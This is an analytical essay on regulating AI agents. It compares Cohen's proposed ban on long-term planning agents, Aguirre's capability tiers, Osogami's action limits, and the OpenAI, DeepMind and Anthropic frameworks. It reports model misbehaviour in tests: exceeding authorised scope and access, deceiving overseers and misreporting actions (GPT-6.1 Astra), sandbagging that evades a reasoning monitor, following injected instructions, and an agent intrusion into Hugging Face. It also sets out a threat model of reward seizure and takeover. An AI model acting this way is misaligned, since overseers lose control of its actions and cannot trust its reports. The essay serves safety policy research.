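This definition does not mention harm. Cohen said that some long-term planning agents would in theory be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody yet knows how to make benign ones. The hazardous property is therefore a type of design that people cannot yet make safe, and an agent has it even if it has never behaved badly.

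Cohen's main example is an agent that developers train by reinforcement learning over long horizons. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives a system a numerical reward when it does well, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that it earns more reward. Cohen would exempt a model that only imitates people, because its text is about as effective at achieving a goal as the person's own text would have been. Predicting what a person would write next may require superhuman ability, however, and Cohen accepts that someone might unlock that ability by retraining the model towards another objective.

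Some agents trained by reinforcement learning would also fall outside the definition. Cohen has proposed one that works with a person in a sealed room and is trained only on the reward it earns before the door opens. It might understand the outside world well, but changing that world could not increase its reward.

### Why good behaviour in a test proves little

Cohen's case for treating these agents as dangerous comes from an earlier paper of his in *AI Magazine*. In the Center for AI Policy interview he explained its assumptions about the agent:

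- It forms and checks hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do.
- It gathers information whenever the information is worth more than it costs.
- It doesn't rule out in advance that interfering with the source of its reward would bring high reward.
- It can experiment with that source without extreme cost.
- It has some course of action that would succeed in taking over human infrastructure.

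An agent that meets these conditions would probably learn that it could get more reward by controlling the reward itself than by doing its task. Once it had set the reward to the maximum, its only remaining incentive would be to stop anyone from interfering. It could never reduce the chance of interference to zero, so it would always have a reason to use more resources to lower that chance further. Cohen concludes that human extinction would be a likely side effect.

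The assumption about interfering with the reward is open to dispute. An agent might learn habits that earned reward in training and never try to seize the reward signal. Cohen answers that agents perform better in a complicated world if they consider many hypotheses about what brings reward, so the most capable agents are likely to consider the hypothesis that seizing the signal does. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about how training will turn out. Cohen also makes no claim about which kinds of agents developers will build.

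Testing cannot easily establish whether such an agent is safe. If an evaluator gives the agent a real opportunity to escape, a failed test is the disaster the test was meant to prevent. If the opportunity is fake, the result is informative only if the agent doesn't recognise the test. An agent that does recognise it has a reason to behave well, because passing leads to release. Cohen warns that years of successful tests on less perceptive agents would provide no evidence about an agent that could tell it was being tested.

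Cohen's argument goes further than the usual doubts about testing. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, the UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Better evaluations might remove that limitation, whereas Cohen's problem gets worse as agents improve. But his argument applies only to agents that could escape if they tried. An evaluator can safely give a weaker agent a real opportunity and see what happens, so the proposal also needs a capability threshold.

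### A ban that depends on design and resources

*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, Cohen's institute at the University of California, Berkeley, quotes the central rule that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents) and says that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) quotes the article's test of capability, which counts a system as "dangerously capable" if its developer trained it with enough resources that it could potentially show the dangerous capabilities. The article doesn't specify how much is enough, and Osogami notes that training compute is the only specific measure it suggests. In the interview, Cohen proposed that regulators list the capabilities an agent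 would need to escape, then estimate the resources and training methods that could produce them. He gave no firm figure, but thought the safe level might be 10^20-something FLOP or even 10^30-something.

This is an AND rule, as the table shows.

| | Enough resources to be dangerously capable | Too few resources |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term planner by design | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Another design, such as pure imitation of people | Allowed | Allowed |

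The property comes from the design and training, so an agent cannot avoid the ban by behaving well in a test, though a developer could avoid it by misdescribing the training. The word "potentially" also makes the capability condition broad enough to cover an agent that was built with ample resources but turns out to be mediocre, and a good test result does not exempt it. By contrast, the EU Act and the drafts of California's SB 1047 both gave developers a way to argue that a capable model was safe.

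The planning condition still makes the ban narrower than one based on compute alone. Most of the treaty proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* regulate by training compute, with thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, and one would prohibit all development above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That treaty would ban a chatbot trained above that level purely to imitate human text, but the rule in *Science* would allow it.

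### Three properties and five tiers

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would grade systems instead of sorting them into two groups. He argues that the most acute risks arise where autonomy, generality and intelligence all reach a high level, and he defines each one:

- **Strong autonomy:** the system can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or someone can easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots have it, but GPT-4 does not.
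- **Strong generality:** it has a wide range of uses, performs tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 has it, but AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, does not.
- **Strong intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, across a broad range if it is a general model. AlphaFold and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 have it, but GPT-4 does not.

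The number of strong properties determines the tier. Most of the duties involve a safety case, which is a documented, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case approved by national authorities |
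| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level, and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees limits on risk, with requirements such as controllability, a kill switch nobody can remove and alignment with human values |
| 4 | More than 10^27 FLOP in training, or more than 10^20 FLOP per second in operation | Forbidden | Forbidden |

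Generality and intelligence together amount to high general capability, and autonomy is the hazardous property. A passive system that is general and expert falls into tier 2, and adding autonomy moves it to tier 3. This combined criterion imposes heavier duties when a capable system is autonomous, but still imposes some when it is not. Tier 4 depends on compute alone and lasts until an international agreement lifts the cap.

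Counting properties treats them as interchangeable. A trading bot that outperforms human experts is strong in autonomy and intelligence, so it falls into the same tier as an expert chatbot that takes no actions. Dangerous skills don't count, so a narrow, passive system with expert knowledge of viruses would be in tier 1, with no duties before training. Aguirre suggests in a note that such a system should probably go in a higher tier. The scheme would then need a separate rule for biology, as Biden's order had.

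The limit on operating speed covers the compute used to run a model, which limits on training compute miss. By Aguirre's rough estimate, o3 would have needed 10^20 FLOP per second to solve a set of abstract puzzles as quickly as people do. That is right at the operating cap, even though every model of the time had used less compute in training than the training cap allowed.

Aguirre expects tiered regulation to take years, so he also proposes a liability change that could come sooner. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would be liable for any harm without proof of fault, and every company responsible for the system would share that liability. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or safe, or that its compute was no more than a tenth of the caps. A system would count as passive only if its ability to act alone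 stayed very limited even after modest modification. As in the drafts of SB 1047, the developer would have to prove that the hazard is absent, but under Aguirre's proposal an agency or accredited auditor would have to approve the safety case. Credible estimates would be enough for the compute exemption.

### A coding agent in the tiers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit with which Aguirre is affiliated, sets out almost the same tiers in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) and applies them to actual systems. It puts AlphaFold (expert but narrow) and GPT-3 (general but not very competent) in tier 1, and o3 (both general and expert) in tier 2.

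A typical coding agent of 2026 would probably rank higher. Suppose a user describes a software bug to it and leaves. The agent searches the files, writes a fix, runs the tests and tries again, for several hours if necessary. Its general language model gives it strong generality. If it performs at expert level in programming and a broad range of other subjects, it has strong intelligence. Working for hours without supervision gives it strong autonomy, so it belongs in tier 3.

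The same model in a chat window, where it can only answer questions, looks like a tier 2 system. The Future of Life Institute's version of the scheme classifies a system by what it can do, while Aguirre's version also counts what someone could easily make it do. Connecting a chatbot to a set of tools is easy, so under his definition the chat version probably belongs in tier 3 as well. Annex XIII of the EU Act also lists autonomy and access to tools, but only as factors for the Commission to weigh.

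Aguirre may not have intended tier 3 to include such agents. His table describes the tier as artificial general intelligence, which he defines elsewhere as doing roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above expert level. He thought o3 with tools was possibly one level below that. But an agent can meet his definitions of the three strong properties without being able to do everything an expert can, so a regulator would have to decide whether the label or the definitions determine which agents belong in tier 3.

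The choice matters because the Future of Life Institute would require a mathematical proof that a tier 3 system is controllable, including that it will never resist being turned off. Aguirre writes that such proofs are possible today for fairly short programs and simple properties. Until proof techniques improve a great deal, the institute's version of tier 3 would in practice ban these systems.

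### Limiting the number of actions

Osogami objects that training-compute thresholds miss the ability an agent gains at inference, for example by searching through many possible plans before it acts. The objection also applies to the ban proposed in *Science*, because a developer might stay below the resource threshold and still build a dangerously capable planner.

Adding a limit on inference compute seems the obvious repair, but Osogami gives four reasons why it would not be enough:

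- Researchers know much less about how performance grows with inference compute than with training compute, and the growth varies by task and model.
- Many people can run the same agent in parallel. The more copies there are, the more likely it is that one will find a harmful shortcut.
- An agent can store results and use them later, so it isn't clear where one run ends and the next begins.
- An agent that keeps learning can turn a long search into a single step. It then reaches the same result with little computation.

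He would instead limit how many actions an agent takes in a row without human involvement. Developers can exclude actions that are dangerous in themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon, and a few harmless actions in combination carry little risk. But nobody can be confident that a sequence of thousands or millions of actions is safe when an agent has optimised it for a goal.

The regulator raises the limit one action at a time, accepting sequences of up to T actions if there is enough evidence that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions has very low risk. Osogami compares this with compute thresholds, where a good record for models trained with 10^24 FLOP might justify accepting models trained with 10^25. An agent that reaches its limit before finishing can consult a person and continue under careful supervision.

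Osogami would apply the limit to agents "regardless of how they are developed", so it depends on an affordance rather than on general capability and is not a combined criterion. He wants training compute to be one part of a wider system of regulation, but doesn't explain how a regulator should combine it with his limit. His limits would vary by type of agent, so a simple bidding bot could have a very high limit if it had a good safety record and could do nothing except place bids.

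The rule depends heavily on what counts as one action. An agent that contacts 500 websites individually takes 500 actions, but it could also write a program that contacts all of them and run it as a single action. Osogami suggests counting actions with tangible effects outside the agent and ignoring internal reasoning. On that basis, the regulator should count all 500 contacts in either case. He would count the actions of collaborating agents jointly, but he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

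The problem Cohen describes also affects the evidence for raising the limit. An agent might behave well for T − 1 actions because it is waiting for a better opportunity, and Osogami himself warns that an agent might act harmlessly until a predetermined date. Unlike the ban in *Science*, a limit on actions depends on past behaviour, but it also restricts how much an agent can do before a person checks on it, which would be useful even if the regulator had misjudged the agent.

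Such a limit is practical only if a developer can reduce an agent's autonomy without making the underlying model less capable. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, not an inevitable result of growing capability. That is convincing for an agent that runs on its developer's servers, but if anyone can download the model, users decide how much autonomy it has. Aguirre also suspects it may be hard to build a very capable, general system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

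### Are the agents of 2026 long-term planners?

Suppose the developer of the coding agent first trained a model on human text, then used reinforcement learning on software tasks that take several hundred steps. The agent received a reward only if the finished software passed its tests.

The reward supplies the "given goal" in the definition of a long-term planning agent. It is less clear that the agent prefers one plan to another. Read strictly, the definition requires the agent to compare plans explicitly, but training may only have given it habits that usually lead to working software. Cohen presumably intends a broader reading, since he treats long-horizon reinforcement learning as the main example of the category.

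The definition doesn't specify how long a "long time horizon" is. Several hours is long for a programming task but short for taking over human infrastructure. The developer might argue that its agent is short-sighted because the agent's reward depends only on the current task, but Cohen's short-sighted design also needs a sealed room. A coding agent with internet access can affect the outside world before its task ends, and some of those effects could increase its reward.

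In September 2024, Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that chatbots were an "unholy hybrid". He said they were technically reinforcement learners if people's ratings had served as rewards in training, but weak ones, because most of their ability came from imitating text. That judgement depends on the balance between imitation and reinforcement learning in training. Epoch AI's account of reasoning models suggests that this balance began to shift at about the time of the interview, as developers got much more out of post-training. In a March talk, *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) said that AI companies may be heading towards the problem of agents with an incentive to control their own reward.

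An agent trained this way probably meets the planning condition on the broader reading. We can't tell whether the ban would apply to it, because nobody has set the capability threshold. A workable law would also need a rule for hybrids. It could, for instance, count the compute used for reinforcement learning on tasks longer than 100 actions, and treat a model as a planner if that compute exceeds 10^24 FLOP. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, 10% of it on such tasks, would have used 3 × 10^24 FLOP on them and would count as a planner. These numbers are invented, but a developer could calculate how much compute it used on long tasks from its own training records.

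### Who would decide, and from what records

The proposals would give regulators quite different evidence.

| Proposal | Who decides | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Regulators | Design, training and resources | Permission or prohibition of development |
| Aguirre | National authorities, with independent auditors | Safety cases and compute reports | Duties according to tier |
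| Osogami | A regulatory authority | Permitted actions, the proposed limit and evidence that shorter sequences are safe | A decision on deployment |

Cohen and colleagues propose mandatory reporting and controls on production. To recognise a long-term planner, a regulator would probably need to know what the developer rewarded, how long the training tasks were and how much compute each stage used. Most of this information exists only inside the developer.

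The regulator would also need to know where the training data came from. A developer could train a planner, then train a second model to imitate records of its successful work. The second model would never have received a reward, but it would have learned from a planner rather than from people. When Aguirre counts compute, he adds the compute behind a large model to the total for any smaller model that learns from its outputs, and traces this history back until a person has significantly changed the material. A regulator could trace the planning property in the same way.

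Aguirre also wants technical checks on what companies report. Developers would report compute for any model above 10^25 FLOP in training or 10^18 FLOP per second in operation. They would start with quarterly good-faith estimates and eventually attach cryptographic proof of the totals to each of the model's outputs. Compute totals would not be enough to identify a long-term planner, because they don't show what the developer rewarded the model for doing. Another technique on his list, "attested training", would be more useful because it could prove which code and data went into a model.

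Osogami proposes that the agent count its own actions and shut down when it reaches the limit. Developers and deployers who don't comply would face legal penalties. He lists reliable shutdown as an open question. A counter outside the agent, on the developer's servers, would be safer because the rule is meant for agents that might evade control.

### The cost of banning useful agents

The Center for AI Policy host told Cohen that many people would support a ban on systems that threaten their families, but would worry that it might also cover systems that help them. Cohen conceded that a ban would stop some harmless agents. To reduce that number, he would exempt systems trained with too little compute to be dangerous and systems that purely imitate people. Regulators could narrow the ban as researchers learned which agents would decline an opportunity to escape, and relax it once they could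 verify that an agent was safe. He doubted that anyone could draw the boundary very tightly, and thought it was too risky for governments to wait until someone did.

This protects small agents and imitative chatbots, but not the powerful agents that companies most want for long, difficult work. In his 2026 talk, Cohen named several possible solutions to the reward problem, including imitation, short-sightedness and pessimism (choosing actions by their worst plausible outcome). He said that all of them appear to make a system less capable. The rule would therefore still sacrifice some capability even if regulators classified every agent correctly. That loss would give companies and countries a reason to avoid the rule, which is why Cohen expects international coordination to be necessary.

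Aguirre thinks that people "may lose surprisingly little". They could still use what he calls Tool AI, which is powerful but lacks at least one of the three properties or remains under guaranteed human control. Medical researchers, for example, could use expert software without being replaced by an autonomous agent. He acknowledges that some cures would take longer and that this is a real loss, but argues that humanity can wait until more powerful systems are safe and still get their benefits. This is a good argument against rushing to build a system that might end human control. It is weaker for the coding agent, which could face the same tier 3 duties even though it could do much less harm.

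Osogami says he intends to slow the growth of autonomy, but his rule would leave more agents in use. With a limit of 200 actions, a coding agent could still do a job that takes 1,000 if a person reviewed its work four times along the way. Companies could probably accept this if a reviewer could understand 200 actions in a few minutes. If the review took hours, they would lose much of the benefit of using an agent, and reviewers would be tempted to approve work they hadn't checked.

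## AI developers' frameworks: capability triggers and separate judgements of behaviour

Osogami, Aguirre and Cohen would have regulators decide how capable and autonomous an agent may be. For now, AI developers make most of these decisions themselves, under safety frameworks that they write and can change. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all start from what a model can do. They consider its tendencies later, when they decide whether their safeguards are good enough, or in a separate assessment. In September 2026, OpenAI restricted the release of one model because it was skilled at hacking and withheld another because of how it behaved.

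### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

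In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- With the help of tools, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

Neither condition concerns whether the model would attack anyone unprompted. OpenAI even tries to remove one tendency, refusal, from the measurement, by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses or by counting each refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 63.3% on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats, well below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning sign. With refusals counted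 as correct, it scored 90%, a difference of 16 questions. The adjusted score is an upper bound, because the model might have got some of those questions wrong, but it avoids the problem in Vanschoren's proposal, where a model that refuses looks as safe as one that does not know the answer.

OpenAI's framework uses general capability mainly to decide what to test. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier. Because this screening comes before testing, a weak model with bad tendencies would normally not be tested.

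### How tendencies count at OpenAI

OpenAI also has five "research categories", which it studies but does not track as closely. Two of them, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, explicitly cover both "ability and propensity". Sandbagging means performing differently in a test than in real conditions. Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers and planting weaknesses in safety code.

If OpenAI rates a model High or Critical in any tracked category and finds that the model can undermine safeguards or tends to, the company must show that its safeguards would still work. A harmful propensity therefore leads to stricter requirements for a capable model without changing its class.

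A model's tendency to behave well can make it easier to release. To argue that a model won't cause severe harm on its own initiative, OpenAI may claim that the model applies human values consistently in new situations and has shown very few signs of deception or scheming. OpenAI can also argue that the model can't carry out tasks alone, that oversight would catch harmful behaviour, or that the model lacks the access it would need.

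In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch interprets the framework as requiring safeguards against a misaligned model only when the model has High cyber capability and is used internally at large scale. OpenAI's reason is that a model with this capability that can also work alone for long periods could get past the company's isolation and monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose track of every other risk. The framework also lists a broader response for long-range autonomy, under which any High or Critical model would need a report on misalignment safeguards.

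### DeepMind's threshold for undermining human control

Google DeepMind has gone further in setting a threshold for the risk of a misaligned model. In February 2025, it introduced an approach to "deceptive alignment", the risk that an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control (Google DeepMind, 2025). The approach begins with instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out what steps would serve a goal. A model that is good at this might conclude that avoiding its overseers would serve its goal.

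The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still described these levels as exploratory and did not link them to any criteria for accepting risk. Version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), changed that in April 2026. Under its new threshold, the model's instrumental reasoning must give it enough of two abilities:

- **Situational awareness:** it can discover and use relevant details of the setting in which it runs.
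- **Stealth:** it can get around basic oversight.

A model has enough of both when, without additional safeguards, DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

The threshold depends entirely on capability. DeepMind considers a model's risk acceptable if it reaches none of the company's thresholds, because it should lack the capabilities needed to contribute much to serious harm. Under this framework, a weak model could therefore scheme at every opportunity without needing stronger safeguards.

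DeepMind can justify releasing a model above the threshold by showing either that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level or that the model is "very unlikely" to have the propensities needed for a material risk of significant harm. In either case, it must also judge that its security is adequate.

In effect, DeepMind requires extra safeguards only for a model that could evade basic oversight and might be inclined to do so. Three hypothetical models illustrate this. The first lies often but is too clumsy to evade basic oversight, so it stays below the capability threshold. The second could evade oversight, but extensive tests convince DeepMind that it is very unlikely to try, so DeepMind could release it without relying on extra safeguards. The third has the same ability and sometimes disables its monitors, so it needs effective safeguards.

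This resembles an AND rule, but with the burden of proof reversed, as in the drafts of California's SB 1047, so the safeguards are still required if the tests are inconclusive. DeepMind decides for itself whether its evidence is convincing.

Developers can no longer rely on a model's good tendencies at higher levels of capability. DeepMind has two thresholds for models that do AI research. A model reaches the lower one when its use has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. It reaches the higher one when it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. At both levels, propensity is only one consideration in judging whether the safeguards are adequate. This is sensible if Cohen is right that good test results are less reassuring as agents become better at recognising tests.

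DeepMind's criteria for reassessing a model have a weakness, because an updated version with the same capabilities but worse tendencies would not trigger another full capability assessment. That assessment is required only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the improvement could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. DeepMind does promise periodic reviews of misalignment risk for models above the stealth threshold, and these may consider propensities, but much depends on how often it carries them out. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk considers the new framework an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

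### Anthropic's risk reports

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* relied on fixed capability thresholds. Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It centres on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, and provides for external review. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle. A flexible policy can take account of a model's abilities, tendencies and setting together, but it makes it harder for outsiders to predict which results would stop a release.

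One of Anthropic's triggers dates from the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, when the company promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". It published one for Claude Opus 4.6. Like the proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues for the EU, this trigger compares a model's general capability with that of a reference model. A model's propensity doesn't affect whether Anthropic must produce a report, though it should affect the report's conclusions.

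Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports a finding on the model's capability in chemical and biological weapons and separately rates misalignment as "low". The low rating doesn't weaken the weapons finding, because a well-aligned model may still have knowledge that an attacker could use. A finding of limited weapons capability wouldn't show that the model is well aligned, either.

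The table compares one threshold from each company.

| Company | Example of a threshold | Does propensity affect whether a model crosses it? | Where propensity counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Critical cyber capability | No | Safeguards and the decision to release |
| Google DeepMind | Stealth and situational awareness | No | Can remove the need for extra safeguards at this level; one factor among several at higher levels |
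| Anthropic | Clearly more capable than Opus 4.5 | No | The assessment of sabotage or misalignment |

All three arrangements are compatible with the EU's Code of Practice, which lets a company define its risk tiers by capability alone.

### GPT-6 Astra: better behaved and more dangerous

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the classification on 1 September. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level.

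The classification relied on evidence of skill. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws made public more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

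Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on most tests of behaviour. The table gives OpenAI's results, and lower figures are better.

| Behaviour in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around an automatic reviewer that has blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks off-limits infrastructure during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
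| Follows improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causes a misaligned outcome in realistic office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI designed several of these tests to provoke bad behaviour and ran them without some of its usual protections, so the figures don't measure how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI also warns that a result of zero doesn't prove that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, Astra sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, although it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

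Astra's improved behaviour did not lower its class. OpenAI released the model on 3 September but initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access for defenders later. It also added monitoring that can stop the model when it appears to act without authorisation. Good behaviour was part of the case for release, alongside refusals, access controls and monitoring.

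OpenAI had also introduced tests of behaviour that could block internal use of Astra models before release. The tests followed a July incident, not involving Astra, in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes another new rule requiring monitoring during all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models "of Sol capability or higher". This rule uses general capability to determine which models are monitored for bad behaviour, so it is close to the "screen, then test" rule.

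The *Preparedness Framework* calls for OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In practice, OpenAI paused some work, continued some under stricter controls and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. It said that Astra's safeguards were sufficient and that it would revise the framework. OpenAI had set the threshold well before the model reached it, but worked out much of the response when it already had the model.

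### GPT-6.1 Astra: withheld for its behaviour

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it reported its work to users.

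Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays The Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not accurately disclose its actions in some tests, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back for instructions.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up too easily when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Persistence is a practical example of the two-sided propensities that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe, because an agent can persist too little or too much. A rule that rewarded less persistence would favour a model that stopped at every obstacle, so OpenAI needs a measure that distinguishes trying another permitted method from ignoring a restriction.

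The statement gives no score for the model and no figure for the threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether the model narrowly missed a threshold set beforehand or managers decided after seeing the results that they were not good enough.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company assesses, at each stage of research, internal use and public release, whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The company relies more on isolation during training, when it knows less about the model's tendencies, and more on alignment and system-level controls as access widens. This assessment combines capability, affordance and propensity, but OpenAI does not provide a rule that others could apply.

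### A single rule for both models

Jain's statement did not give GPT-6.1 Astra's cyber classification. Suppose that it is also Critical, which is likely for a new version of Astra, and that GPT-6 Astra passes a test for staying within its authority but GPT-6.1 Astra fails it. The table shows what several simple rules would do in this case.

| Rule | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict every model with Critical cyber skill | Restricted | Restricted |
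| Withhold every model that fails the behaviour test | Released normally | Withheld |
| Withhold only a model that has the skill and fails the test (AND) | Released normally | Withheld |
| Restrict a model that has the skill or fails the test (OR) | Restricted | Restricted |
| Restrict a model with the skill, and withhold it if it also fails the test | Restricted | Withheld |

Only the last rule, a combined criterion with two possible consequences, produces both of OpenAI's decisions. Skill alone restricts who can use the model, while skill and a harmful tendency together block its release. A rule with a single consequence could not have produced both decisions, whether it joined the criteria with AND or OR.

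It is less clear that OpenAI follows such a rule. If GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra but better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the tests in the system card, OpenAI withheld a model that behaved better than one it had already released. That would suggest that it tolerates less misbehaviour from a more skilled model. But OpenAI may instead have raised its standard for every new model, whatever its cyber skill. It built some of these tests only after the Hugging Face incident, and says it has strengthened its alignment requirements since then.

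### Misuse needs no harmful tendency in the model

The best reason for keeping the tracks separate is that in an attack, the harmful intent comes from the attacker, not the model. A model could respect every limit its user set and still write attack software if the user asked for it. Faithful instruction-following is reassuring about loss of control, but it makes a skilled model more useful to a criminal.

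Refusal is the tendency that protects against misuse, and attackers try to defeat it. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around refusals, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%, chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other filters that can block an answer or flag an account. Still, the calculation shows why a high refusal rate should not by itself take a skilled model out of the class.

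Refusals may also disappear if someone obtains the model's weights, as Google DeepMind warns, but the skill would remain. If an AND rule let good behaviour cancel a finding of weapons skill, the classification would depend on behaviour, which is easier to change than skill.

Misuse and loss of control also require different protections. Identity checks and access limits help against a malicious customer but do little about an AI agent that acts without permission inside the company. DeepMind considers its normal staff checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by employees, so its extra misuse safeguards apply only to outside release. Its safeguards against misalignment also apply to high-risk internal use.

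A misuse rule based on a model's capabilities also hinders legitimate users. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interfere at first with more defensive security work than it ultimately intends. Evidence that the model is honest would not solve this problem, because defenders and attackers may ask for the same thing. Giving verified defenders more access is a better remedy because it addresses the user's intentions rather than the model's.

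### Loss of control needs ability and tendency

When nobody has asked the model to cause harm, its own tendencies matter much more. A simple way to express the risk is as a product:

risk of losing control = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries)

The risk is close to zero if either of the first two factors is, so the case for combining the criteria is much stronger here than for misuse.

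A model's ability also affects how strict the threshold for its behaviour should be. OpenAI argues that deception and unauthorised access create increasingly serious risks as models gain capabilities such as hacking. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company will accept one serious incident per million tasks. If one in 10,000 of a model's unauthorised actions leads to a serious incident, it can take such an action in at most 1% of its tasks. If one in 100 of a more skilled model's unauthorised actions leads to a serious incident, the limit falls to 0.01%. A single threshold for behaviour would therefore be too strict for some models or too lenient for others.

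A capable model may be able to hide what it can do, which complicates the use of capability thresholds. OpenAI told Astra to perform badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same kind of monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

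Astra was following instructions, so this is evidence of ability and not of a tendency to cheat. But it weakens any framework that tests ability first and considers tendencies only if the model passes a threshold. A model inclined to hide its stealth abilities could score below DeepMind's stealth threshold, and its inclination would then never be considered. The same applies to misuse, since a model could conceal its knowledge of weapons. OpenAI's answer to sandbagging is to test in a way that overcomes it, or to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability.

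Separate tracks are therefore the better starting point, provided that each company checks for sandbagging before it trusts a low capability score. For misuse, dangerous skill should be enough to require safeguards. For loss of control, a company could relax safeguards if it has good evidence that the model lacks the dangerous tendency, but it should give that evidence less weight as the model becomes more capable. DeepMind's written rules come close to this. OpenAI reached similar results in September, but it has not published the limit on unauthorised behaviour that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet.

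## How well hazardous properties can be measured, and which errors each rule makes

Google DeepMind can release a model without added safeguards, even if the model is able to evade basic oversight, when the evidence persuades the company that the model is very unlikely to try. If that evidence is wrong, the company releases a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. The opposite mistake is to restrict a harmless model unnecessarily. Using two tests instead of one can make either mistake more or less common, depending on how the rule combines them.

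### Two imperfect tests and 200 models

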